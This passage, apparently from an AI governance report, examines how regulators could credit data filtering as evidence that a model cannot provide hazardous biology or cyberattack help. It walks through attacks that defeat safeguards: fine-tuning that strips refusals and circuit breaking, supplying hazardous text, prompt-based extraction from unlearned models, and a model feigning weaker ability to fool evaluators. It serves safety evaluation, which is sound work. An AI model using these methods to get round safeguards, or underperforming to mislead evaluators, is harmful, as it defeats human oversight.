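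The premise about attackers depends heavily on whether the weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They stress that these groups interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. A recovery cost of $100,000 would put the attack beyond most individuals, but once one group has paid it and shared the weights, others can use them without paying it. For an open-weight model, the relevant budget is therefore that of the strongest attacker who might publish the result.

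Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer that adds web search to a filtered model would have to re-examine the third premise even if it did not change the weights.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities instead. If a regulator were 95% confident in each of the six premises, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 74% confident that all six held (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). In practice the premises are not independent, since a poor filter would weaken several at once, but the calculation still shows why a safety case in which every premise looks fairly solid may not justify removing another safeguard.

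### Why failed attacks do not establish a lower limit

Suppose a test team restores a model's virology knowledge for $5,000. The recovery cost is then at most $5,000, and could be lower if someone else finds a cheaper method. If another team spends $50,000 on a different model and fails, it has shown only that its own attacks did not work, and another attack at that price might still succeed.

The reason is that testers try only some of the attacks that the budget allows:

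lowest cost among the attacks tried ≥ lowest cost among all allowed attacks

Each successful attempt to recover the capability sets an upper limit on the resources recovery requires, but the developer has to establish a lower limit. A single success using fewer resources than that limit refutes the developer's claim, which can't be proved by failed attempts, however many there are.

Ordinary capability tests have the same problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of common software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them after repeated attempts, so the original score had reflected the testers' methods as well as the model's ability.

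Work on defences against fine-tuning shows a similar gap. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers who propose such defences often claim to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attack them, the best defences last only several hundred. This difference can arise without cheating, because an outside team has more reason to keep looking after the obvious attacks fail.

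A mathematical proof could in principle supply the missing lower limit, but it would have to bound the progress of every allowed attack. Rosati and colleagues derive conditions under which an attack must succeed within a certain number of steps, which they note is again an upper limit. They also prove that the absence of the relevant information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

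For now, a regulator has to infer the lower limit from the quality of the search. Barnett and Thiergart argue that misuse tests work only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Privileged access can give evaluators an advantage, such as permission to fine-tune a model that outsiders can only chat with, but they lose most of that advantage when the developer publishes the weights. Goemans and colleagues propose that, in the most demanding cases, testers keep searching until further work brings diminishing returns and they know of no method that would predictably yield a large improvement. This rule makes a failed attack more informative, although an attacker may still have better data or a better idea.

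### Three pass marks

The claim must also specify the capability level at which the attack counts as successful. A regulator could set this level in at least three ways, which measure different things.

Under parity with the twin, the attacker succeeds by bringing the filtered model up to the level of the model trained without the filter. The developer passes if a clear gap remains after the attack. This threshold is useful for measuring what the filter contributed, because the two models otherwise share the same training, but it is a poor measure of danger. A filtered model that matches a weak twin may be harmless, and one that stays well below a very capable twin may still be dangerous.

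An absolute danger level is a fixed threshold that does not depend on other models. Older industries define such thresholds by harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers usually define them by capability instead, because nobody can yet reliably calculate how much harm follows from a given test score.

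Anthropic, for example, set a threshold in advance for trials that measured how much its models helped experts with biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. On that advice, a result of 1.97 should be much weaker evidence of inability than 1.2 would be.

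The remaining mark is added help over models already available, which specialists call marginal risk. The developer passes if its model, after the attack, gives attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. This is a sensible test before a release, but the result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each developer compares its new model with the latest ones, total risk can rise steadily while every release appears to add almost nothing. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies already allow them to weaken safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

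European transport regulators use a comparative rule too, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That works if the existing systems are acceptably safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that widely available AI models without sufficient safeguards can already cause significant harm, so they make a poor standard for new ones. A regulator can reduce the problem by fixing the baseline at a past date. It should also state any increase in risk in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

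OpenAI used two of these marks in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose pretraining data it had filtered for hazardous biological knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and let it browse the web during the biology training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model still did not reach "High" capability, an absolute level in OpenAI's policy. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model's score, so OpenAI judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do. Neither finding establishes how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not compare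 the model with an unfiltered twin.

In an invented example, a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 on virology tasks and sets the danger level at 60. It will credit a filter only if the filtered model stays at least 10 points below its unfiltered twin. It also tolerates up to 5 points of added help. Testers spend $50,000 attacking each model. Afterwards, the filtered model scores 48, its twin 50, and the best model already available 35.

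| Pass mark | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with the twin | 48 against 50 | Fail: the attack has undone nearly all of the filter's effect |
| Absolute danger level | 48 against 60 | Pass: the model remains below the danger level |
| Added help | 48 against 35 | Fail: attackers gain 13 points |

The model and its twin are both below the danger level, so that result can't be credited to the filter. Six months later, another company releases a model that scores 55 after the same attack. The filtered model now passes on added help, although nobody has changed it. The developer then builds a larger model that scores 65 with the filter and 85 without it. This model passes on parity and fails on the danger level, because its filter works but does not remove enough.

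A regulator deciding whether to grant credit should therefore require the system to stay below an absolute danger level, and should use the twin to check that the filter is what keeps it there. Added help can inform the decision whether to release a model, but it is not evidence that the design works.

The burden of proof matters for all three marks, because a small or noisy test can miss a real problem. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) illustrates this with software upgrades. Suppose the new version is worse by 0.20, the permitted loss is 0.05, and the test has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that allows the release unless the test detects harm would pass this version about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if the developer had to show that the loss is within the limit. By the same logic, a developer should have to show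 that its model is below the danger level after allowing for the error in the test, and not just that the test found "no significant difference" from a safe model.

### What design adds to test results

A developer would also run most of these tests on a model that merely seemed incapable. A sceptic could conclude that the design adds nothing, since the regulator will rely on the test results either way.

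But the interpretation of a failed test depends partly on the model's design. Suppose that a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time when the capability is present. If a regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it, a test that doesn't find it raises the regulator's confidence in the inability to about 77%. If good evidence about the filter has already made the regulator 90% confident, the same result raises that confidence to about 97%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is standard probability. The developer has to justify the higher starting confidence with records and error rates.

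Evidence about the design also does not depend on the model's own answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an evaluator can establish that two systems differ but not that they are the same. A capable model could imitate a weaker one if it can work out which answers its evaluator would be unable to tell apart, and harder questioning might not expose it. Records of the training data can be wrong or incomplete, but the model cannot alter them by underperforming.

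A design also leads to predictions that could turn out false. Further training on unrelated text may bring back knowledge that a model has merely learned to suppress, but it should have little effect if the model never had that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not improve on the virology questions, while a safeguard added after training to an unfiltered model quickly stopped working. A developer with only a list of tests its model failed would have no reason to expect either result.

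*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system instead of on capability tests. Data filtering falls well short of providing that understanding, because researchers do not fully understand which texts produce which capabilities. The sceptic is also largely right about how hard the capability would be to recover. Knowing that a developer removed the texts gives some reason to expect a slow recovery, but only attacks can measure how slow. The design therefore adds most support to the first two premises and much less to the fourth.

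### Pass-or-fail credit and limited credit

A regulator could grant full credit to every design that passes and none to the rest. This rule is easy to apply, and developers know what they have to achieve. But it turns a small difference in a test score into a large difference in safeguards, and it encourages developers to aim just below the threshold. It also hides the attack budget, since a model that resisted a $1,000 attack and one that resisted a $1 million attack would both be called "incapable".

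The regulator could instead limit the credit to the level of attacker effort that the developer has shown the model can withstand. Suppose a model runs on the developer's servers and has resisted every attack testers could mount through the chat window, but nobody has tested it against fine-tuning. The regulator could let the developer relax the screening of ordinary conversations about virology while strict controls remain on who may fine-tune the model. The NRC similarly gives small reactors partial credit.

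Limited credit fits the evidence better, but the regulator should set it below the largest attack that failed. The difference between several hundred steps and tens of thousands in the *TamperBench* comparison suggests that a small margin would not be enough when only the developer has run the attacks. The credit should also carry a date, because attacks become cheaper as computing prices fall and methods improve.

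For an open-weight model, most of the advantage disappears. The developer cannot relax safeguards only for weak attackers, because everyone receives the same weights and a strong attacker who restores the capability can share it. The regulator can still record how much effort the model withstood, but the decision to allow the release is close to pass or fail. To pass, the developer would have to show that the model withstands attacks at the budget of the strongest attacker likely to share the result.

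## Testing safeguards singly and in combination

A developer can support the first two premises of an inability claim, that the removal step worked and that the model therefore lacks the capability, by testing one safeguard at a time. The third premise concerns the system as people would use it, so it needs tests of safeguards, tools and documents together. *Deep Ignorance* includes both kinds of experiment. Comparing them to the separate-effects and integral tests used in nuclear licensing is only an analogy, and one that O'Brien and colleagues do not make. It is useful because their combined experiments exposed a weakness that tests of each safeguard alone would have missed.

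### The filter and the unfiltered twin

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million English web documents, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material, nearly a third of which came from academic papers and Wikipedia articles. They added extra science to this last stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the filter to have a measurable effect. The filtered models had the same size and settings as the unfiltered one, and the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to make up for the documents that the filter removed. Any difference between the filtered and unfiltered models should therefore come from the filter or from chance.

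To build the filter, the researchers used another language model to extract technical terms from papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. The final list had 6,178 terms. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the last stage. The milder filter differed only in the last stage, where its classifier cut the share removed to 5.0%.

### What the filter achieved alone

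O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 four-choice questions. The questions cover facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Dropping the easily guessed questions left 868. The researchers also put 1,076 questions in a second format, called cloze, which hides the choices from the model. They counted as the model's choice the answer to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, adjusted for the answer's length.

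| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General skills (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, which suggests that filtering removed almost all of their knowledge of biology. On the multiple-choice questions, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the twin, so about half of the advantage remained. Some of that may be skill at spotting implausible choices rather than knowledge of biology. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the easily guessed questions that the researchers had set aside.

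The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing practice questions along with the biology, which would make the model worse at exams in general. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the twin and the mildly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had been screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them hardly changed.

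The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on a collection that included the papers behind the exam questions. The longest attack in ten earlier studies they reviewed had lasted 3,000 steps. All the models improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. They also tried fine-tuning on 80,000 of the documents the filter had flagged as most hazardous, but this worked less well than the papers, which suggests that the main attack was demanding.

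They describe the outcome as resistance and do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. They consider 10,000 steps not a very large attack in absolute terms. Rosati and colleagues reanalysed the released models and dispute that the filter makes them resistant.

### Filtering and circuit breaking together

As a language model processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Circuit breaking is further training that makes the activations for hazardous text unlike the originals while leaving those for harmless text mostly unchanged. The model then answers badly on the hazardous subject, even if the knowledge is still in its weights.

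In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking and filtering had nearly opposite strengths. A model protected only by circuit breaking performed at the level of the unfiltered model again after a short fine-tuning attack. But filtering offers no protection when the user supplies the missing facts. The researchers tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then giving models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking still answered badly when the abstract contained the answer.

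Finally, the researchers combined the attacks by fine-tuning the models and then supplying the abstracts. None of the models withstood this.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Supplying hazardous text | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

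Using filtering and circuit breaking together fails against an attacker who combines fine-tuning with supplied text, probably because one safeguard depends on the other. A filtered model is safe against supplied text only while circuit breaking works, and a little fine-tuning disables circuit breaking. The attacker can then put the text in the prompt without restoring the knowledge that filtering removed. A developer with results only for the separate attacks could miss this and plausibly argue that the two safeguards cover everything, since filtering deals with fine-tuning and circuit breaking deals with supplied text.

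The AP600's storage tank depended in the same way on the valves that lowered the pressure. An integral test can find such a dependence in an AI system only if it combines attacks as well as safeguards.

The effect on the recovery cost is easy to write down. The attacker will take the cheaper of two routes:

recovery cost = the smaller of (retraining the knowledge) and (disabling circuit breaking + finding the text)

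Suppose that retraining the knowledge costs $20,000, disabling circuit breaking costs $100 and finding the right text costs $500. The recovery cost is $600, because the attacker can skip retraining and take the other two steps. If the developer improves the filter until retraining costs $200,000, the recovery cost is still $600. A regulator who credited the better filter would be crediting an improvement that does not hinder this attacker.

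The experiment made one part of the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice, because the abstract always contained the answer. A real attacker has to find the right document and recognise it, which may be hard for the most dangerous information. In that case, finding the text would take most of the effort. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, by giving trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents and withholding it from everyone else.

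Two further experiments in *Deep Ignorance* show why a regulator should not assume that each added safeguard increases protection. In one, O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false biology to the training data of a filtered model, expecting false beliefs to make correct ones harder to learn. The false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on the proxy test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the model exploit patterns in the questions.

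The other experiment used smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights, from a different research group, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text instead of biology. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt, and scored the attack's success on a scale where higher is worse. A stronger version of circuit breaking, which adds training against simulated attacks, cut the score from 0.67 to 0.09 on the unfiltered model but only from 0.85 to 0.70 on the filtered one. A developer that had tested this safeguard only on the unfiltered model would have badly overestimated its value on the filtered one. Ordinary circuit breaking did not have this problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending results from these small models to large ones.

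All these experiments were closer to component tests than to tests of a complete deployed system. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no instruction training and did not search for documents themselves, and no one monitored their use.

### What a component test should include

A regulator needs to know how well the filter works alone before it considers combinations. The basic measure is the miss rate, the share of hazardous documents that get through. The often-quoted 98% catch rate in *Deep Ignorance* is for the keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on expert-labelled papers that they had not used to build it, and on versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The test set also contained web documents, but the researchers had picked these from documents the list had already flagged, so none could count as a miss. The figure therefore does not establish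 how much hazardous material the list missed on the web, the source of most of the training data.

A regulator could close this gap with planted documents. Testers would write or collect documents with known proxy content, secretly mix them into the raw data before the developer runs the filter, count how many get through, and remove those before training. If none of 300 planted documents gets through, the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate for documents of that kind is below about 1%. The result applies only to similar documents, so the planted set should include forum posts, translations, and hazardous passages inside otherwise harmless text. These embedded passages matter most for filters that work token by token, like those in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

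Interpreting a miss rate also requires a scale that relates it to what the model learns. Shilov and colleagues built one in their work on knowledge localisation. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately mislabelled a chosen share of the Spanish stories. With ordinary filtering, the models' Spanish improved quickly once even a few of these stories got past the filter. The researchers then trained unprotected models on known amounts of Spanish text to measure how much produces a given level of skill.

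On that scale, a localised model trained on 144 million mislabelled Spanish tokens was about as good at Spanish as an unprotected model trained on 965,000. In effect, less than 1% of the mislabelled text had leaked into the part of the model that remained. Filtering has no comparable protection, because a missed document trains the whole model as usual. A developer that relies on filtering therefore needs a lower miss rate for the same result, and the regulator could use a scale like this to work out how low.

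#### Twins

A single unfiltered twin is a weak basis for comparison, because models trained in the same way still differ by chance. *TARE* (2026) gives an example from an unlearning benchmark, in which five models were each trained without the material to be forgotten. The benchmark scores how closely two models match. A model compared with itself scores 1, and any score above 0.05 passes. When the researchers compared the five models with one another, all ten pairs passed, but their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. This spread gives some idea of how much a comparison can depend on which twin the developer happened to train.

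Chance may also have affected the results in *Deep Ignorance*. One of the four general tests asks for the last word of a passage, and the mildly filtered model beat the twin on it by 7 points. Removing virology is unlikely to have caused this improvement. If differences between training runs can produce a 7-point gap, the 9-point fall on the hazardous multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence that filtering had an effect. However, O'Brien and colleagues trained four versions with different combinations of the strict and milder filters, and all four scored well below the twin, with 34% to 37% on multiple choice and 24% to 27% on cloze. The study did not include a second unfiltered model, which would have helped show how much scores vary between training runs.

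The twin must also know enough for a loss of knowledge to be visible. O'Brien and colleagues' twin answered about half of the full WMDP-Bio correctly. On the harder multiple-choice set, it scored 43%, while six popular open models of similar size scored between 52% and 65%. The filter may have a different effect on a model that would have learned as much as those six without it. Extra twins are affordable at this size, since the compute contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000, but training a second copy of one of the largest models would be a serious expense.

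#### Question formats

The test format can affect which safeguard appears better, as well as how much knowledge appears to remain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions but higher scores on cloze questions. Attacks on the models' activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. They suggest that these attacks taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

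*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger disagreement. Its method cut a model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The method had mostly taught the model to refuse, so a developer that tested only open-ended requests would have overestimated the loss of capability. Someone who could narrow a problem down to a few options could still use the model to choose among them.

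A regulator should ask for tests that use at least multiple-choice, cloze and open-ended questions, and base its decision on the format in which the model scores highest, because a low score in one format may mean only that the format is hard for the model. A score well above what either guessing or shortcuts would produce is evidence that some knowledge remains.

#### General ability

A safeguard can lower a model's score on hazardous tasks by making the whole model worse. General tests can detect this, but only if they include subjects close to the one removed. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to remove biology from models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. A narrow filter dropped only biology articles, while a broad one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

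The model with the broad filter became slightly better than the unfiltered one at history, culture and geography, because more of its training was on those subjects. But in medicine, chemistry and the environment, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less computation. The equivalent loss was 7% for the narrow filter and 38% for knowledge localisation. Testing only general knowledge would have made the broad filter look best and hidden its main drawback.

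Damage to the model can also distort a test of recovery. The localised model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, so its resistance to fine-tuning might have meant only that a weaker model learns more slowly. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this by running the same attack on copies of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their error on general knowledge matched that of the finished localised model.

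The localised model took about as many steps to regain its biology knowledge as the matched narrow-filter model. It kept a lead over the matched broad-filter model only for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore does not account for all of its resistance. Under this control, the localised model's error on biology also fell faster at the start than the narrow-filter model's, and Shilov and colleagues infer that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially. Developers routinely save copies during training, so a regulator could require this control without adding much work.

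An average can also be misleading if a few words with very large errors make a model seem to lack knowledge of a whole subject. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that errors had risen broadly across the biology text.

### Why unlearning needs a harder test

Unlearned models often do very well on ordinary component tests but quickly recover the targeted knowledge when fine-tuned. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues applied RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on a chosen subject in a random direction. The unlearned model regained its biology knowledge after 50 fine-tuning steps, while the two filtered models took 325 and 350 steps and the localised model took 350.

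Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, separated the starting score from the speed of recovery more clearly. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and trained models with up to about a billion weights. One model had only its training data filtered, and another had the same filtering followed by RMU. For a third, they interrupted pretraining after every 50 steps to take a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as a matching model trained on unfiltered data.

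| Safeguard (largest models) | Extra error on medical questions before the attack | Medical tokens needed to match the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filter, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filter, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the model with RMU scored the lowest of the three on medical questions, so a regulator who ranked the safeguards by those scores would have put RMU first. But that model needed only about one and a half times as much text as the filtered model to recover, while the model with suppression during pretraining needed 20 times as much. Timing seems to matter a great deal, since RMU and suppression both actively damage the model's handling of medicine, but only suppression, which was used throughout pretraining, had a lasting effect.

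Glarou and Jaggi's filtering result is a reason not to generalise from *Deep Ignorance*. Their filter gave way after about 100,000 tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still trailed after 300 million. These numbers are not directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to exam questions. The other two papers measured how well the model predicted text, which can improve before the model can answer any questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most effective learning rate and schedule for attacking each model.

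An attacker can sometimes extract information from an unlearned model without retraining it. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented authors, then tried to remove some of those facts with four unlearning methods. Several methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting, where 1 is the best possible score. The researchers then had another language model write and refine prompts to extract the facts, using tricks such as role-play and false authority. Between 73% and 84% of the responses leaked information, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning.

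Those percentages are rough because the attacks covered only 40 questions about two authors, and the automatic judge agreed with human checks in only seven of ten cases. Asking the questions in other languages produced leaks just 3% of the time, so not every change of wording works. Still, the gap between the standard measure and the attack is too large for the judge's errors alone to explain.

Indirect questions can also draw out facts that direct ones do not. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared questions about a single fact with questions that require the model to connect several facts. Under attacks that supplied no new knowledge, models treated with five unlearning methods generally leaked more on the second kind of question. This suggests the methods had blocked the most direct path to a fact but left its links to other facts in place.

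As a general explanation, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress what the model outputs while its internal activations still carry the knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of the field, in which no method family produced a model equivalent to one trained without the material. They add that the usual benchmarks, including WMDP, detect suppressed outputs well but cannot certify removal.

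Unlearning can still be useful on a developer's own servers, where attackers cannot fine-tune the model and other safeguards screen for suspicious prompts. But a regulator should not treat it as evidence of designed inability without a test of whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. One easy test is fine-tuning on harmless text, which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood and their circuit-breaking models did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that such fine-tuning tends to restore knowledge that an unlearned model had supposedly forgotten. An attack with hazardous text should follow, because passing the first test rules out only the shallowest kinds of hiding.

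### What proxy tests leave out

Every experiment in this area measures a substitute for the dangerous capability. This lets researchers publish their data and attack methods, because the subject is Spanish, medicine or harmless facts about viruses. But they must then also show that a model that fails on the substitute would be unable to help with the dangerous task.

WMDP-Bio covers only part of that step because it tests only factual knowledge. A model could score badly and still help with planning, purchasing or troubleshooting, which the questions don't cover. A high score also doesn't mean that a model would be useful to someone at a laboratory bench. O'Brien and colleagues list as limitations their reliance on multiple-choice questions, one model size and a single hazardous subject.

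The exam and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* also share a source. The exam questions came from a collection of expert-labelled papers, and O'Brien and colleagues extracted the filter's keywords from the same collection. The filter was therefore well suited to removing the material the exam covered. If the collection omitted a dangerous topic, the filter could miss it and the exam would not reveal the mistake. The abstracts in the open-book test also came from that collection.

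This is a sensible design for finding out whether filtering can work at all. For a decision about credit, testers should write their questions from papers that the developer did not use to build the filter and keep the questions private. They could also withhold a whole topic from the developer's list of examples and check whether the filter still removes it.

Small models may also know too little to be tested on the hazardous subject itself. For this reason, Shilov and colleagues did not use the WMDP benchmark and relied on prediction error, which they acknowledge may not reflect performance on real tasks. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability their models assigned to the correct answer to each medical question, because the share of correct answers can stay near chance in models that small. Such measures can detect small changes in knowledge, which can help a developer choose between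 safeguards. But there is no agreed level at which they indicate danger, so a regulator cannot use them to establish that the chosen safeguard is good enough.

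## Testing the whole system against strong attackers

Scores on substitute questions measure how a model performs alone, but a real attacker would combine it with other tools and keep trying after a failure. A whole-system test measures what capable people can get from the complete AI system. The closest nuclear equivalent is a test of a complete plant, such as the EBR-II shutdown tests in Idaho. The comparison is loose because the engineers chose which pumps to stop, while an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes method when one fails.

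### How hard the testers try

The test's outcome depends heavily on *elicitation strength*, or how much access, skill, equipment and time the testers have to draw out a model's best performance. The skills they need include machine learning and knowledge of the dangerous subject. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration unless it also states how the testers elicited them.

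Suppose two reports each describe a filtered model that failed every virology task. In the first test, two generalists typed questions into a chat window for a week. In the second, six machine-learning engineers and two virologists had the weights, a fine-tuning budget and three months. Only the second test would help a developer justify publishing the weights.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends describing the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This prevents a developer from deciding, after its testers fail, that they were as strong as any attacker worth worrying about. The choice of attacker can also change the verdict. Zhang notes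 that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Ruling out help for a novice would require different evidence.

Access also affects the definition of a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. By this definition, a model that translates French only when the prompt contains a French dictionary has not shown that it can translate French. This definition is too narrow for a regulator, because an attacker can supply the dictionary, and anyone with the weights can also train the model.

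### The system an attacker could assemble

Testers should first train the model to stop refusing, or they may mistake refusal for inability. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the released version scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them.

Testers should then add search and a collection of documents, since a filtered model can use hazardous text that someone supplies. They also need agent software, which lets a model run commands, track its progress and retry failed steps.

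The test should also include other models. An attacker could split up a dangerous task, giving the harmless-looking parts to a highly capable model that would refuse the whole task and the rest to an unrestricted open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. An open-weight model that lacks dangerous knowledge could therefore still help someone get that knowledge from another company's model.

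*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily disable the filters released with it, so testers should leave those filters out. A developer that hosts its own model may want credit for data filtering so that it can relax its screening of conversations. Testers should then switch off the screening, because the regulator needs to know whether the system would be safe without it.

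### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The attacker could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

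The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it to answer public and in-house question sets using a web browser. They also gave it laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For cyberattacks, they gave it access to a computer terminal and trained it on 264 security puzzles.

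Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get by tricking a closed model. The comparison with o3 also gave a reference point for danger, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level.

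| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

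SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training made little difference to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model succeeded in the simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's solutions, and tried two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system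 probably could not.

The study is unusually informative because OpenAI attacked the model with its best training methods and described the attacker it had in mind. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison was therefore cautious, because it would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. However, the study could also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, because the agent software was simple and the training data were small and covered only some of the relevant skills.

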